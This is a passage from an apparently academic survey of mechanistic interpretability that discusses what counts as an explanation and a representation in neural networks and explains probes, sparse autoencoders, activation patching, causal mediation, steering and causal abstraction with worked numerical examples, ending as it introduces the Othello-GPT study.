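Even so, the circuit covers one function in the early layers of one network, which is well short of a holistic explanation. Kästner and Crook present it as a proof of principle. They accept that this kind of research takes many more resources than applying ready-made methods and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

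### Why a complete trace explains little

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, so they ask for more than a true record. A full trace of the computation, the "straightforward explanation", leaves nothing out, but it isn't compressed. A record of a pendulum's position over an hour might fill many pages, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce the whole record and also predict the next hour. Similarly, a trace of an addition covers only that sum, whereas an explanation in terms of carrying digits covers all sums. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

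Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions that its explanations must meet.

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It is about the network, not the software around it | The chatbot knew the result because it searched the web |
| Ontic | It refers to real entities | The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
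| Causal-mechanistic | It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps | The rod grew longer because all metals expand when heated |
| Falsifiable | Some possible observation would count against it | The network can add because it has a gift for numbers |

The explanation of the rod only cites a law, so it fails for the reason Cummins gives. A causal-mechanistic explanation would add that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. The account of a network that adds by carrying can meet all four conditions if it identifies the activations that hold the carry. It is then falsifiable, because resetting those activations should change the tens digit.

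A full trace also seems to meet the four conditions. It is about the network, lists real activations, leaves no gaps, and would be wrong if any number in it were wrong. So the conditions distinguish mechanistic explanations from other kinds, but they don't identify which mechanistic explanations are good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present them only as necessary conditions.

The model-level condition also has a drawback. People mostly use AI systems that combine a model with tools, search or other models, and an explanation of each model may not be enough to predict what the combination will do.

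Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it describes match the network's activations at each layer. If a device adds single-digit numbers by looking up every answer in a table, an explanation in terms of carrying is behaviourally faithful to the device but not explanatorily faithful.

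### How a network works and how training produced it

How a network works is a different question from how it came to work that way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes constitutive explanations, such as how people store memories of events, from etiological ones, such as how children develop the ability to recall events. Both describe causes, but an etiological explanation describes the system's past, while a constitutive one describes its parts as they are now.

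Research on language models includes both how-explanations and what-explanations. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the field lacks a clear account of how its explanatory strategies differ, and classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies this scheme to in-context learning and to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples.

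Explanations that cover different periods of time explain different things. An induction head's attention to an earlier "Dalloway" helps to explain a single prediction by a finished model. An account of why training produced induction heads would explain why the model has them at all. Grokking is a change that happens during training, so a description of the finished network alone can't explain it.

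Some researchers think that studying how a network is trained gives more understanding than studying the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand that code far better than the trained network's properties. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses a related proposal to describe a network by its architecture, its learning algorithm and the quantity that training optimises. Such a description is short except for the training data. The review asks whether a description of how vision works would have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

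Even a perfect description of a network's training would not explain how the finished network works. Liu and colleagues knew exactly how they had trained their transformers on planetary orbits, but they still had to examine the activations for signs of how each transformer made its predictions.

Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, defends "developmental" accounts as useful but warns that they are only part of an explanation and no panacea. The simplest developmental evidence is a loss curve, a graph of a model's error during training. On its own, it shows only that the model improved, which makes it a series of what-explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more ambitious and calls for a mathematical theory of learning that would explain how the mechanisms inside networks develop, as a complement to mechanistic interpretability.

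### Can an explanation be both short and accurate?

Lillicrap and Kording also raise the deeper problem that a trained network may have no compact description. They argue that with a good enough description, people could write a strong Go program or image classifier without training a network, and in 2019 nobody could. This shows that people lacked such a description, but one may still exist.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation simpler than the model it explains must make some errors. It measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. Suppose f is the model and g is an explanation with K(g) < K(f). If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, which is impossible because that program is shorter than any program that computes f.

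The theorem rules out less than it may seem to. The errors could be very small, and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that a bound based on Kolmogorov complexity does not establish a clear relation between the length of an explanation and the size of its error. A network with many weights can also compute a simple function. For example, if a network with a billion weights correctly adds any two numbers below 100, a very short program computes the same function. Because the theorem is about outputs, it applies to surrogate models as much as to how-explanations.

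This doesn't answer a harder version of the objection. The network with a billion weights might add numbers in such a convoluted way that no short account of its steps is accurate, even though addition is a simple function.

Kästner and Crook reply that researchers don't have to describe every weight. In InceptionV1, many neurons detect the same shape at different angles, so one description covers the whole family. They think researchers can find out only by trying how far a network divides into parts with separate functions. How much error is acceptable depends on the explanation's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more precise one. The curve circuit supports Kästner and Crook's reply for one visual function, but the abilities of a large language model may not simplify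 as well.

A short and accurate explanation could still fail if it relied on concepts that people cannot grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They conjecture, without arguing for it, that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour, and they think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this is true. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar systems. They concede that the brain remains poorly understood after decades of work, but researchers can read and alter every weight and activation in a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

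## When an internal state counts as a representation

People would normally say that the carry in an adding device represents the fact that the units add up to more than 9, though one could also describe it physically, as a gear in a certain position. The first description explains more, because it makes clear why the gear should affect the tens digit, and it also applies to devices that store the carry in some other way. Most how-explanations of neural networks likewise describe internal states by what they represent. *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) describes the aim of research on network internals as finding out what activations and weights represent and which algorithms the model implements.

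In machine learning, people often call any pattern of activations between input and output a "representation". Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, objects to a similar habit in cognitive science. Many researchers there think a theory must posit internal representations to count as cognitive, so anyone who models the mind has a reason to find some in the model. Ramsey's example is a family of neural-network models whose units pass on activation without doing anything recognisably representational. If "representation" covers everything that the input activates and that affects the processing, the representational theory of mind becomes the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which Ramsey calls "utterly vacuous".

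Ramsey accepts that brains and machines may contain representations, but wants the word "representation" to stand for a specific job. Ward (2026) follows Ramsey in calling the task of specifying that job the "job description challenge".

### Measuring information

Part of the job is to carry information. Smoke carries information about fire, because someone who knows whether there is smoke is less uncertain about whether there is a fire. The standard measure is mutual information:

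I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average uncertainty about its value. In bits, it is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which gives 1 for a fair coin and 0 for something certain. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If X and Y are independent, knowing Y doesn't reduce the uncertainty about X, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose half of a network's input texts are in French, and an internal state R, which is either 0 or 1, matches the language 90% of the time for both languages. Let z be the language. Before anyone looks at R, H(z) is 1 bit. Afterwards, one language has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so

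H(z|R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

and R carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the language. An error rate of 10% therefore costs almost half of the information.

A state that matched the language only 10% of the time would also carry 0.53 bits, because one could reverse every reading. So information alone can't explain what it means for a state to be wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first, they reach to the left for things that are on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where those things are. But their internal states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

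Many things carry information about other things. Heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunshine. Mutual information is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Every activation that varies with a network's input carries some information about that input.

Processing cannot add information about the input. The vectors that enter a transformer's first layer carry at least as much information about a sentence's grammar as the activations of any later layer, since the network computes those activations from the vectors. But later layers can put the information into a more usable form. Baker and colleagues compare this to vision. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which objects are in view, but a simple decoder could identify the objects only after the brain had processed the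 signals much further.

Baker and colleagues find that neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use "representation" in three senses. It can mean a state that carries information, a state whose information is usable or relevant to the system's goals, or a state that the system actually uses. They don't rank these senses, because each suits a different purpose. An engineer who wants to reuse a network's activations for a new task needs only usable information. A how-explanation requires the third and strictest sense, because a state that the network never uses is not one of the steps from input to output.

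### The conditions proposed by Yetman and Harding

Yetman proposes that an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions. A driver's map of Toronto can illustrate them, with the layout of the streets as z.

| Condition | What it requires | A map that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | R carries information about z | Someone drew the streets at random |
| Exploitability | S can base its z-related behaviour on that information | The driver can only use the map to soak up spilled milk |
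| Behaviour | Exploiting the information enables robust z-related behaviour | The map shows one route and is useless if a road closes |
| Role | R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour | The driver knows the way and leaves the map in the glovebox |

"Robust" means that small changes in the circumstances don't make much difference to the behaviour. Yetman thinks the four conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. The conditions exclude many cases of carrying information. For example, the map carries information about the inks available at the factory that printed it, but the driver's behaviour has nothing to do with inks, so the map doesn't represent them.

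This is a partial answer to Ramsey. Almost every unit in a network carries information about something and affects the output somehow, so whether a unit represents z depends largely on what counts as z-related behaviour. Yetman allows z to be anything, including a property of the input. If a unit responds to a set of otherwise unrelated texts, one could define z as membership in that set, and the unit would carry perfect information about z. To avoid this trivial result, one has to identify the z-related behaviour without mentioning the unit, for example as making verbs agree with their subjects.

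Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for when a network's activations during a task represent a property. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it (information), if the network uses this information to perform the task (use), and if the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property (misrepresentation). Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a strict definition.

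The point of including misrepresentation is to explain errors. Harding imagines that BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT represents parts of speech and is wrong about this word, in the sense that it leads later layers to process "waltzes" as they would a verb. A network with no information about parts of speech would not misrepresent the word, because it would not represent parts of speech.

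*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a network that compares two pairs of faces. The network has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the expressions match in both pairs or in neither. One internal state normally indicates whether the second pair matches, and the network uses it to choose its answer. If that state takes the value for "same" when the second pair's expressions differ, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents them, and this helps explain the wrong answer.

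Yetman and Harding agree on most of this but differ on two points. One is whether a state counts as a representation only relative to a task. Harding holds that it does, because researchers always examine activations while a network is doing something in particular. Yetman objects that this makes explanations less general. A map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it should also explain how they get between any other two places in the city.

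The two accounts are closer than they look, because both need to specify a range of situations. Mutual information always depends on a range of inputs. The state that carries 0.53 bits when half the texts are French would carry far less if only one text in a thousand were. Yetman also accepts that whether behaviour is robust depends partly on the task and the environment. BERT's rule of thumb about overlapping words works on the common tests and fails on others. Yetman mainly wants the range of situations to be wide.

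Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a representation must be able to misrepresent. Yetman thinks Harding ties representation too closely to success, and gives two counterexamples. A driver who has an accurate map but lines it up with north and south reversed will reliably get lost. A driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain success, which also depends on how the system uses the representation. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state but can't misrepresent, since nobody can know something false.

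These examples show that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. They don't show that a state incapable of error could be a representation, and the map of the highways is wrong about the other streets. The case of knowledge is more relevant, but Harding is concerned with states inside a network, such as one that carries information about parts of speech, and such a state can presumably be wrong about some input. The two accounts will probably agree about most states that researchers find in networks.

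### Dretske's account

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a different way to allow for error, which is to consider how a state came to have its effects. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) sets out and criticises this proposal.

Dretske starts with indication. A state C indicates that F is the case if, given C and certain fixed background conditions, the probability of F is 1. This is much stricter than carrying information about F, since a state that is right 90% of the time doesn't qualify. It also means that a state cannot indicate something false.

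Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar while a light is on. Before training, the rat already has a perceptual state that indicates the light, but the state has no effect on pressing. Conditioning then links the state to pressing because the state indicates the light. According to Dretske, the state has now acquired the function of indicating the light, which makes it a representation. In general, an internal state represents that something is the case if and only if the system recruited the state to cause some movement because the state indicated it. If something else later triggers the rat's state in the dark, the state fails to perform its function and therefore misrepresents.

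Training a neural network looks like recruitment. The learning algorithm strengthens connections from a state if doing so reduces the error, which it often does because the state correlates with something relevant to the task. Harding notes that an artificial system's function is easier to identify than an animal's, because training optimises an explicit quantity. But language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also counts as training.

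One of Ludwig's two main objections is that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. The belief that someone has insulted you may lead you to shout, to plot revenge or to do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. If a state represents something because the system recruited it to cause one particular movement, that recruitment can't explain the other things the state later causes. The problem also arises for networks, where a state that represents a plural subject might affect a verb in one text and a pronoun in another.

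Ludwig's deeper objection is that the fact that C represents the light can't explain why C causes the rat to press the bar, as Dretske wants it to. C gets its function by coming to cause pressing, so having the function can't be the reason it does. C causes pressing because it indicated the light during training. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concludes that Dretske's attempt to build representation out of correlation and function fails, but thinks aspects of the failure point towards a better theory.

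On Dretske's view, whether an internal state represents something depends on its history, which is awkward for explaining how a finished network works. Suppose a computer fault produced a file with exactly the same weights as a trained model. The copy would give the same outputs through the same steps, but its states would represent nothing, because nothing recruited them. Yetman's conditions don't depend on history, so they apply equally to both networks. They therefore suit a how-explanation better, while Dretske's account is more useful for explaining why a trained network has the parts it has.

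### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

Researchers also have to find out which part of a network represents a given property. Williams and colleagues point out that the word "feature" sometimes means a property of the input, such as a curve, and sometimes the part of the network that represents it. Philosophers call the property the content and the part the vehicle.

The simplest candidate for a representation is a single neuron, such as one of the curve detectors in InceptionV1. But in larger networks, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

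Another candidate is a direction in activation space. If a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, its state is the point (3, 4). The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 at that point. A single neuron is a special case, corresponding to a direction such as (1, 0). Directions are plausible carriers of representations because a unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of this kind, so it can compute a direction's strength in one step.

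A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are almost at right angles. According to the hypothesis of superposition, networks use these directions to represent more features than they have neurons. The features then interfere with one another. Suppose two neurons hold three features, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 0). The next layer can use the three directions as weights, which gives weighted sums of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the next layer recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are both present with a strength of 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the same calculation gives each of them a strength of only about 0.5. Superposition therefore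 works best if features rarely occur together.

Yetman cites Henighan and colleagues (2023), who found that networks can store individual training examples, as well as general properties, in superposition. Finding superposition therefore does not show whether a network is generalising or memorising.

If features are in superposition, looking at neurons one by one won't reveal them. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train to pull them apart. Given a vector of activations h, a typical one computes

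a = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = Da + b

where W and D are matrices of weights and b and c are biases. The list a is usually much longer than h, and each column of D is a direction. Together these columns form a dictionary. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λΣaᵢ, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct h accurately while keeping the total activation of the dictionary elements low. The result is that only a few elements are active for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an element most strongly and guess what it stands for. Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet and found elements for the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure and brain sciences, among many others.

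Later results have made researchers more cautious. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the elements in the resulting dictionaries matched. Yetman cites Wu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that probes, which are trained on labelled examples, detect representations more reliably than dictionary elements and generalise better. Dictionaries, however, can reveal features nobody thought to label.

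Feature splitting is another complication. The number and fineness of a dictionary's elements depend on the experimenter's choices, such as the dictionary's size. One dictionary might have a single element for punctuation where another has separate elements for commas and full stops. Williams and colleagues question the usual assumption that one of these dictionaries must be the true one, because they think the right level of description depends on the explanation's purpose. This is a reasonable defence of feature splitting, since coarse and fine descriptions can both be correct. It is less convincing for dictionaries that differ only in their random starting values, because the researchers had no reason to want two different descriptions. An element that appears in only one of them needs other evidence before it can be used in a how-explanation.

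### How a probe works

If researchers already have a property in mind, they can test for it with a probe. Yetman's example is a model that translates between English and French. To find out whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input, one could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on many texts, and record the layer's activations h and the correct label, English or French, for each.
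2. Set some of the texts aside for testing.
3. Use the rest to train a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves the model alone.
4. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels of the texts set aside.

The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Harding uses the fact that this loss, on average, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains about the property once the activations are known. If L is the expected loss, it follows that

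I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Suppose the probe always gives one language a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its loss is about 0.47 bits. If half of the texts are French, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the language. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

Probes are normally small and linear because a powerful one could perform the task itself. The first vectors in a language model already carry information about a sentence's grammar, so a large enough probe could learn to parse the sentence from them, even if the model never did. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. Someone cleverer than you may be able to follow clues that you can't, but if a child can follow them, you probably can too.

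Even a simple probe may succeed by memorising. A probe for parts of speech could learn separately that "dog" is a noun and "the" an article. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, so "dog" might always be 7 and "the" always 3. These labels don't correspond to anything the model could have learned about language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

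Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, while another scores 95% and 60%. The second probe's scores are better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the model's activations, even though it scores slightly lower on them.

When a probe fails, the information may still be there in another form. Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and a linear probe worked. The labels Li and colleagues used didn't fit the network's format. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe cannot combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is in this way,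 because it only computes a weighted sum.

A probe may also detect something other than the property it was trained to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using the activations of LLaMA, an open language model. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. The researchers concluded that the probes had probably found something correlated with truth in the original statements but not in general. Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. That is correct for the original statements, but it doesn't justify the claim that the model represents truth.

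### Decodable information that the network may not use

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present. Suppose an adding device has a lamp that lights up whenever the device carries a 1. A probe could read the carry from the lamp without error. If all 100 pairs of digits are equally likely, the device carries in 45 of them, so the lamp provides about 0.99 bits of information about the carry. But the device would add just as well without the lamp. It does need the gear that holds the carry, but the gear provides the same information as the lamp, so a probe would score the same on both.

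The same uncertainty arises in real networks. Baker and colleagues describe an image classifier trained only to name an object's category. A linear probe could still read the object's pose from the intermediate layers, though not from the input or output layer. This could be because the classifier works out the pose in order to discount it, so that it can recognise a chair from any angle. But the probe would also succeed if the pose were a by-product with no effect on the answer.

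Harding explains why examining a probe more closely can't establish that an internal state represents a property such as part of speech. A probe only models one way the later layers might use information about that property. To find out whether they do use it, researchers have to change the information in the activations and check that the output changes accordingly. If a state represents parts of speech, for example, removing that information should make the model worse at grammar, not merely worse at an unrelated task such as telling dogs from horses.

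## Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

The adding device with a lamp shows how an intervention can succeed where a probe fails. Unscrewing the lamp changes none of the device's answers, but jamming the carry gear at 0 makes it give wrong answers for all 45 pairs that need a carry, such as 5 for 7 + 8.

Researchers can overwrite any activation while a network processes an input and let the later layers continue from the new value. The methods differ mainly in what they replace the original activation with, and this choice affects how to interpret a change in the output.

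### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares this to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities lost when it is damaged. The paper lists common replacements for the activation: zeros, its average over many inputs, its original value plus random noise, and its value on a different input.

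Some of these may be values the component never takes. The average carry over all 100 pairs of digits is 0.45, but the gear has only two positions, and it is unclear what the tens column would do with a gear stuck between them. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zeros in particular can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. If the output then gets much worse, the cause may be the strange value rather than the missing information. An activation from another input is safer, because the component does sometimes take that value. If the carry came from a randomly chosen pair of digits, it would be wrong about half the time.

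Researchers can also use concept erasure, which removes one property from a vector and leaves the rest alone. If the direction (0.6, 0.8) carries the property and the activations are (5, 0), the property's strength is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), where the strength is zero. Geiger and colleagues count an erasure as successful if the network loses the matching ability and keeps its others. For example, erasing "dog" from an image model should make it worse at describing pictures of dogs but not at describing other pictures.

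Ablation can show that a network uses a component or a concept, but not how. If removing a component makes a network worse at addition, that component might have held the carry, one of the digits or the plus sign. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, since another component may hold the same information.

### Patching between two runs

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second input that researchers choose for comparison. With the adding device, one could proceed as follows:

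1. Run the device on 7 + 8 and record the position of the gear, which is 1.
2. Run it on 7 + 1 and record the answer, 8.
3. Run it on 7 + 1 again, but set the gear to the recorded 1.
4. Compare the new answer, 18, with the old one.

The difference is exactly ten, as one would expect if the gear holds the carry.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching between a "clean" input, on which the network shows the behaviour of interest, and a "corrupted" input, on which it doesn't. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary.

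Noising and denoising the same part can give different results. Suppose a device has two gears that both record the carry, and the tens column moves if either is at 1. Denoising one gear in 7 + 1 is enough to produce 18, but noising one gear in 7 + 8 changes nothing, because the other still moves the column. If the column moves only when both gears are at 1, noising one gear breaks the addition, but denoising one gear doesn't restore it. A researcher who used only one method could overlook a gear that matters.

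Path patching narrows the test to a single connection between two components. Researchers let a changed component affect one chosen later component and freeze the others at their original values. With the adding device, this could show that the gear affects the answer through the tens column and not the units column.

### How much of an effect passes through a component

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measures a component's contribution. Its method comes from research on cause and effect in fields such as medicine. A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which may affect the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is an indirect effect. In a network, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

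Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, mostly in versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. Let y be the first probability divided by the second, which is about 0.14. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", y rose to about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change:

TE = (13.1 − 0.14) / 0.14 ≈ 92.6

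To find the indirect effect through a neuron z, one keeps the original text u but sets the neuron to z\*, the value it takes when the text says "man". If y(u; z\*) is the resulting ratio, then

IE = (y(u; z\*) − y(u)) / y(u)

If changing one neuron in this way raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect is 1, a small part of the total effect. The direct effect is the change in the ratio when the text says "man" but the neuron keeps its value from "nurse".

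Researchers can compute these effects exactly because they can run a network on the same text with and without any intervention. In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig and colleagues found that relatively few components carried most of the gender effect. The direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear.

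Effects do not always add up like this, and when they don't, the size of an indirect effect depends on how it is defined. Geiger and colleagues start from the changed input, restore the mediator to its original value and measure how much of the change disappears. In the device where either of two gears can move the tens column, changing the input from 7 + 1 to 7 + 8 raises the tens digit from 0 to 1. By the formula of Vig and colleagues, without the division, the indirect effect through one gear is 1, because setting that gear alone moves the column. By Geiger and colleagues' definition it is 0, because the second gear still moves the column after the first is restored. An indirect effect is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers specify which run they started from.

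### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a fixed vector to a network's activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction, perhaps taken from a probe's weights, and α sets how far the activations move along it. If h is (3, 4), v is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 2, the new activations are (4.2, 5.6), and their component along v rises from 5 to 7. The same vector can be used for every input, so steering is a convenient way to control a model.

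The ability to control a network is weaker evidence about how it works than a successful patching analysis. Geiger and colleagues point out that a successful patching analysis implies an ability to control the network, but control doesn't imply that the analysis would succeed. Suppose the adding device has a peg that always stays in the same position during additions, but that raises the answer by ten if someone pushes it. Pushing the peg gives perfect control over the tens digit, yet the device never uses the peg to add. Patching would reveal this, because copying the peg's position from one run to another never changes an answer.

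### Interchange interventions

Researchers can use patching to test a specific how-explanation by making the same patch in the network and in a proposed algorithm, then comparing the results. Such a patch is called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm computes h = a + b and then h + c.

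For the base input (1, 2, 3), h is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), h is 9 and the output is 15. Putting the source's h into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, researchers first guess where it stores h, say in a group of activations L. They run the network on (4, 5, 6), record L, and then run it on (1, 2, 3) with L set to the recorded values.

If the network returns 12, it passes this test. Any other answer counts against the claim that L holds a + b and may suggest what L holds instead. An answer of 6 means that nothing in L affected the output. An answer of 15 suggests that L holds the whole sum. An answer such as 40 suggests that the network combines numbers in some other way, or that the patch produced a mixture of activations that the later layers can't process normally.

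A single pair of inputs leaves a lot open. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a network that stored a + c in L would also return 12. The source (4, 7, 9) separates these possibilities:

| What L contributes to the output | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
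| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of base and source inputs. With three digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs.

A failed test may mean that the algorithm is wrong or only that L is the wrong location. The network may compute a + b and store it elsewhere, so researchers normally try many locations before giving up on an algorithm. A passed test shows more than a probe can. A probe might read both a + b and c from L, but if patching L never brings the source's c into the answer, the network doesn't use whatever information about c is there.

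### Causal abstraction

If the match is complete, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The definition starts from an alignment, which assigns a separate group of activations to each of the algorithm's variables and gives a rule for translating activations into the variable's values. Some activations may belong to no group. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if, for every input and every intervention i that the rule can translate,

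translation(network after i) = algorithm after translation(i)

In the example, we can patch L in the network and read off the answer, or translate the patch into h = 9 and run the rest of the algorithm. Both methods must give 12.

This is a much stricter requirement than giving the right outputs. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues describes a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three units compute p = ReLU(x − y), q = ReLU(y − x) and r = ReLU(x + y), and its output is (p + q + r)/2. For 7 and 4, the units are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network by first dropping r, then treating p and q as one variable, and finally keeping only the information about which number is larger. The resulting algorithm checks which number is larger and returns it.

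They describe this algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but an interchange intervention shows that it isn't an exact one. With 7 and 4 as the base input and 9 and 2 as the source, the first number is larger in both cases, so the algorithm still returns 7 after patching. In the network, patching changes p from 3 to 7, and the output becomes (7 + 0 + 11)/2 = 9. The units encode the size of the difference as well as its direction. An algorithm that adds half the difference to half the sum passes this test, because the same patch gives 3.5 + 5.5 = 9. Both algorithms return the larger number for every input, so no behavioural test could distinguish them.

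Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on them as a search for approximate causal abstractions. The usual measure of how closely a network matches an algorithm is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which the two give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. The score has to be compared with a baseline, because 50% may be no better than chance if the only possible outputs are yes and no.

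The 2021 paper also applies the method to a real task, judging how pairs of sentences are related. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on a deliberately minimal training set. A network based on BERT got 88% of new pairs right, and an older type of recurrent network got 46%. The algorithm they proposed first works out how matching words and phrases in the two sentences are related, then combines these relations step by step. Using interchange interventions, they found that the BERT network partly followed this algorithm, but found no sign that the recurrent network did. This gives a how-explanation for at least part of the difference in accuracy.

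A variable may also be spread over many neurons that serve other purposes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore patches directions instead of neurons. It uses a learning procedure to search for a rotation of the activations that makes some of the new axes behave like the algorithm's variables. This can find variables that no separate group of neurons encodes, but such a flexible search may also produce misleading matches.

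### Othello-GPT

The best-known early use of interventions to test for a representation appeared in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). At the time, researchers were debating whether language models merely memorise statistics about their training data or also represent the process that produced it. Li and colleagues chose to study the board game Othello because it is simple enough to analyse but has far too many possible games to memorise.

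Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times since the players placed them.

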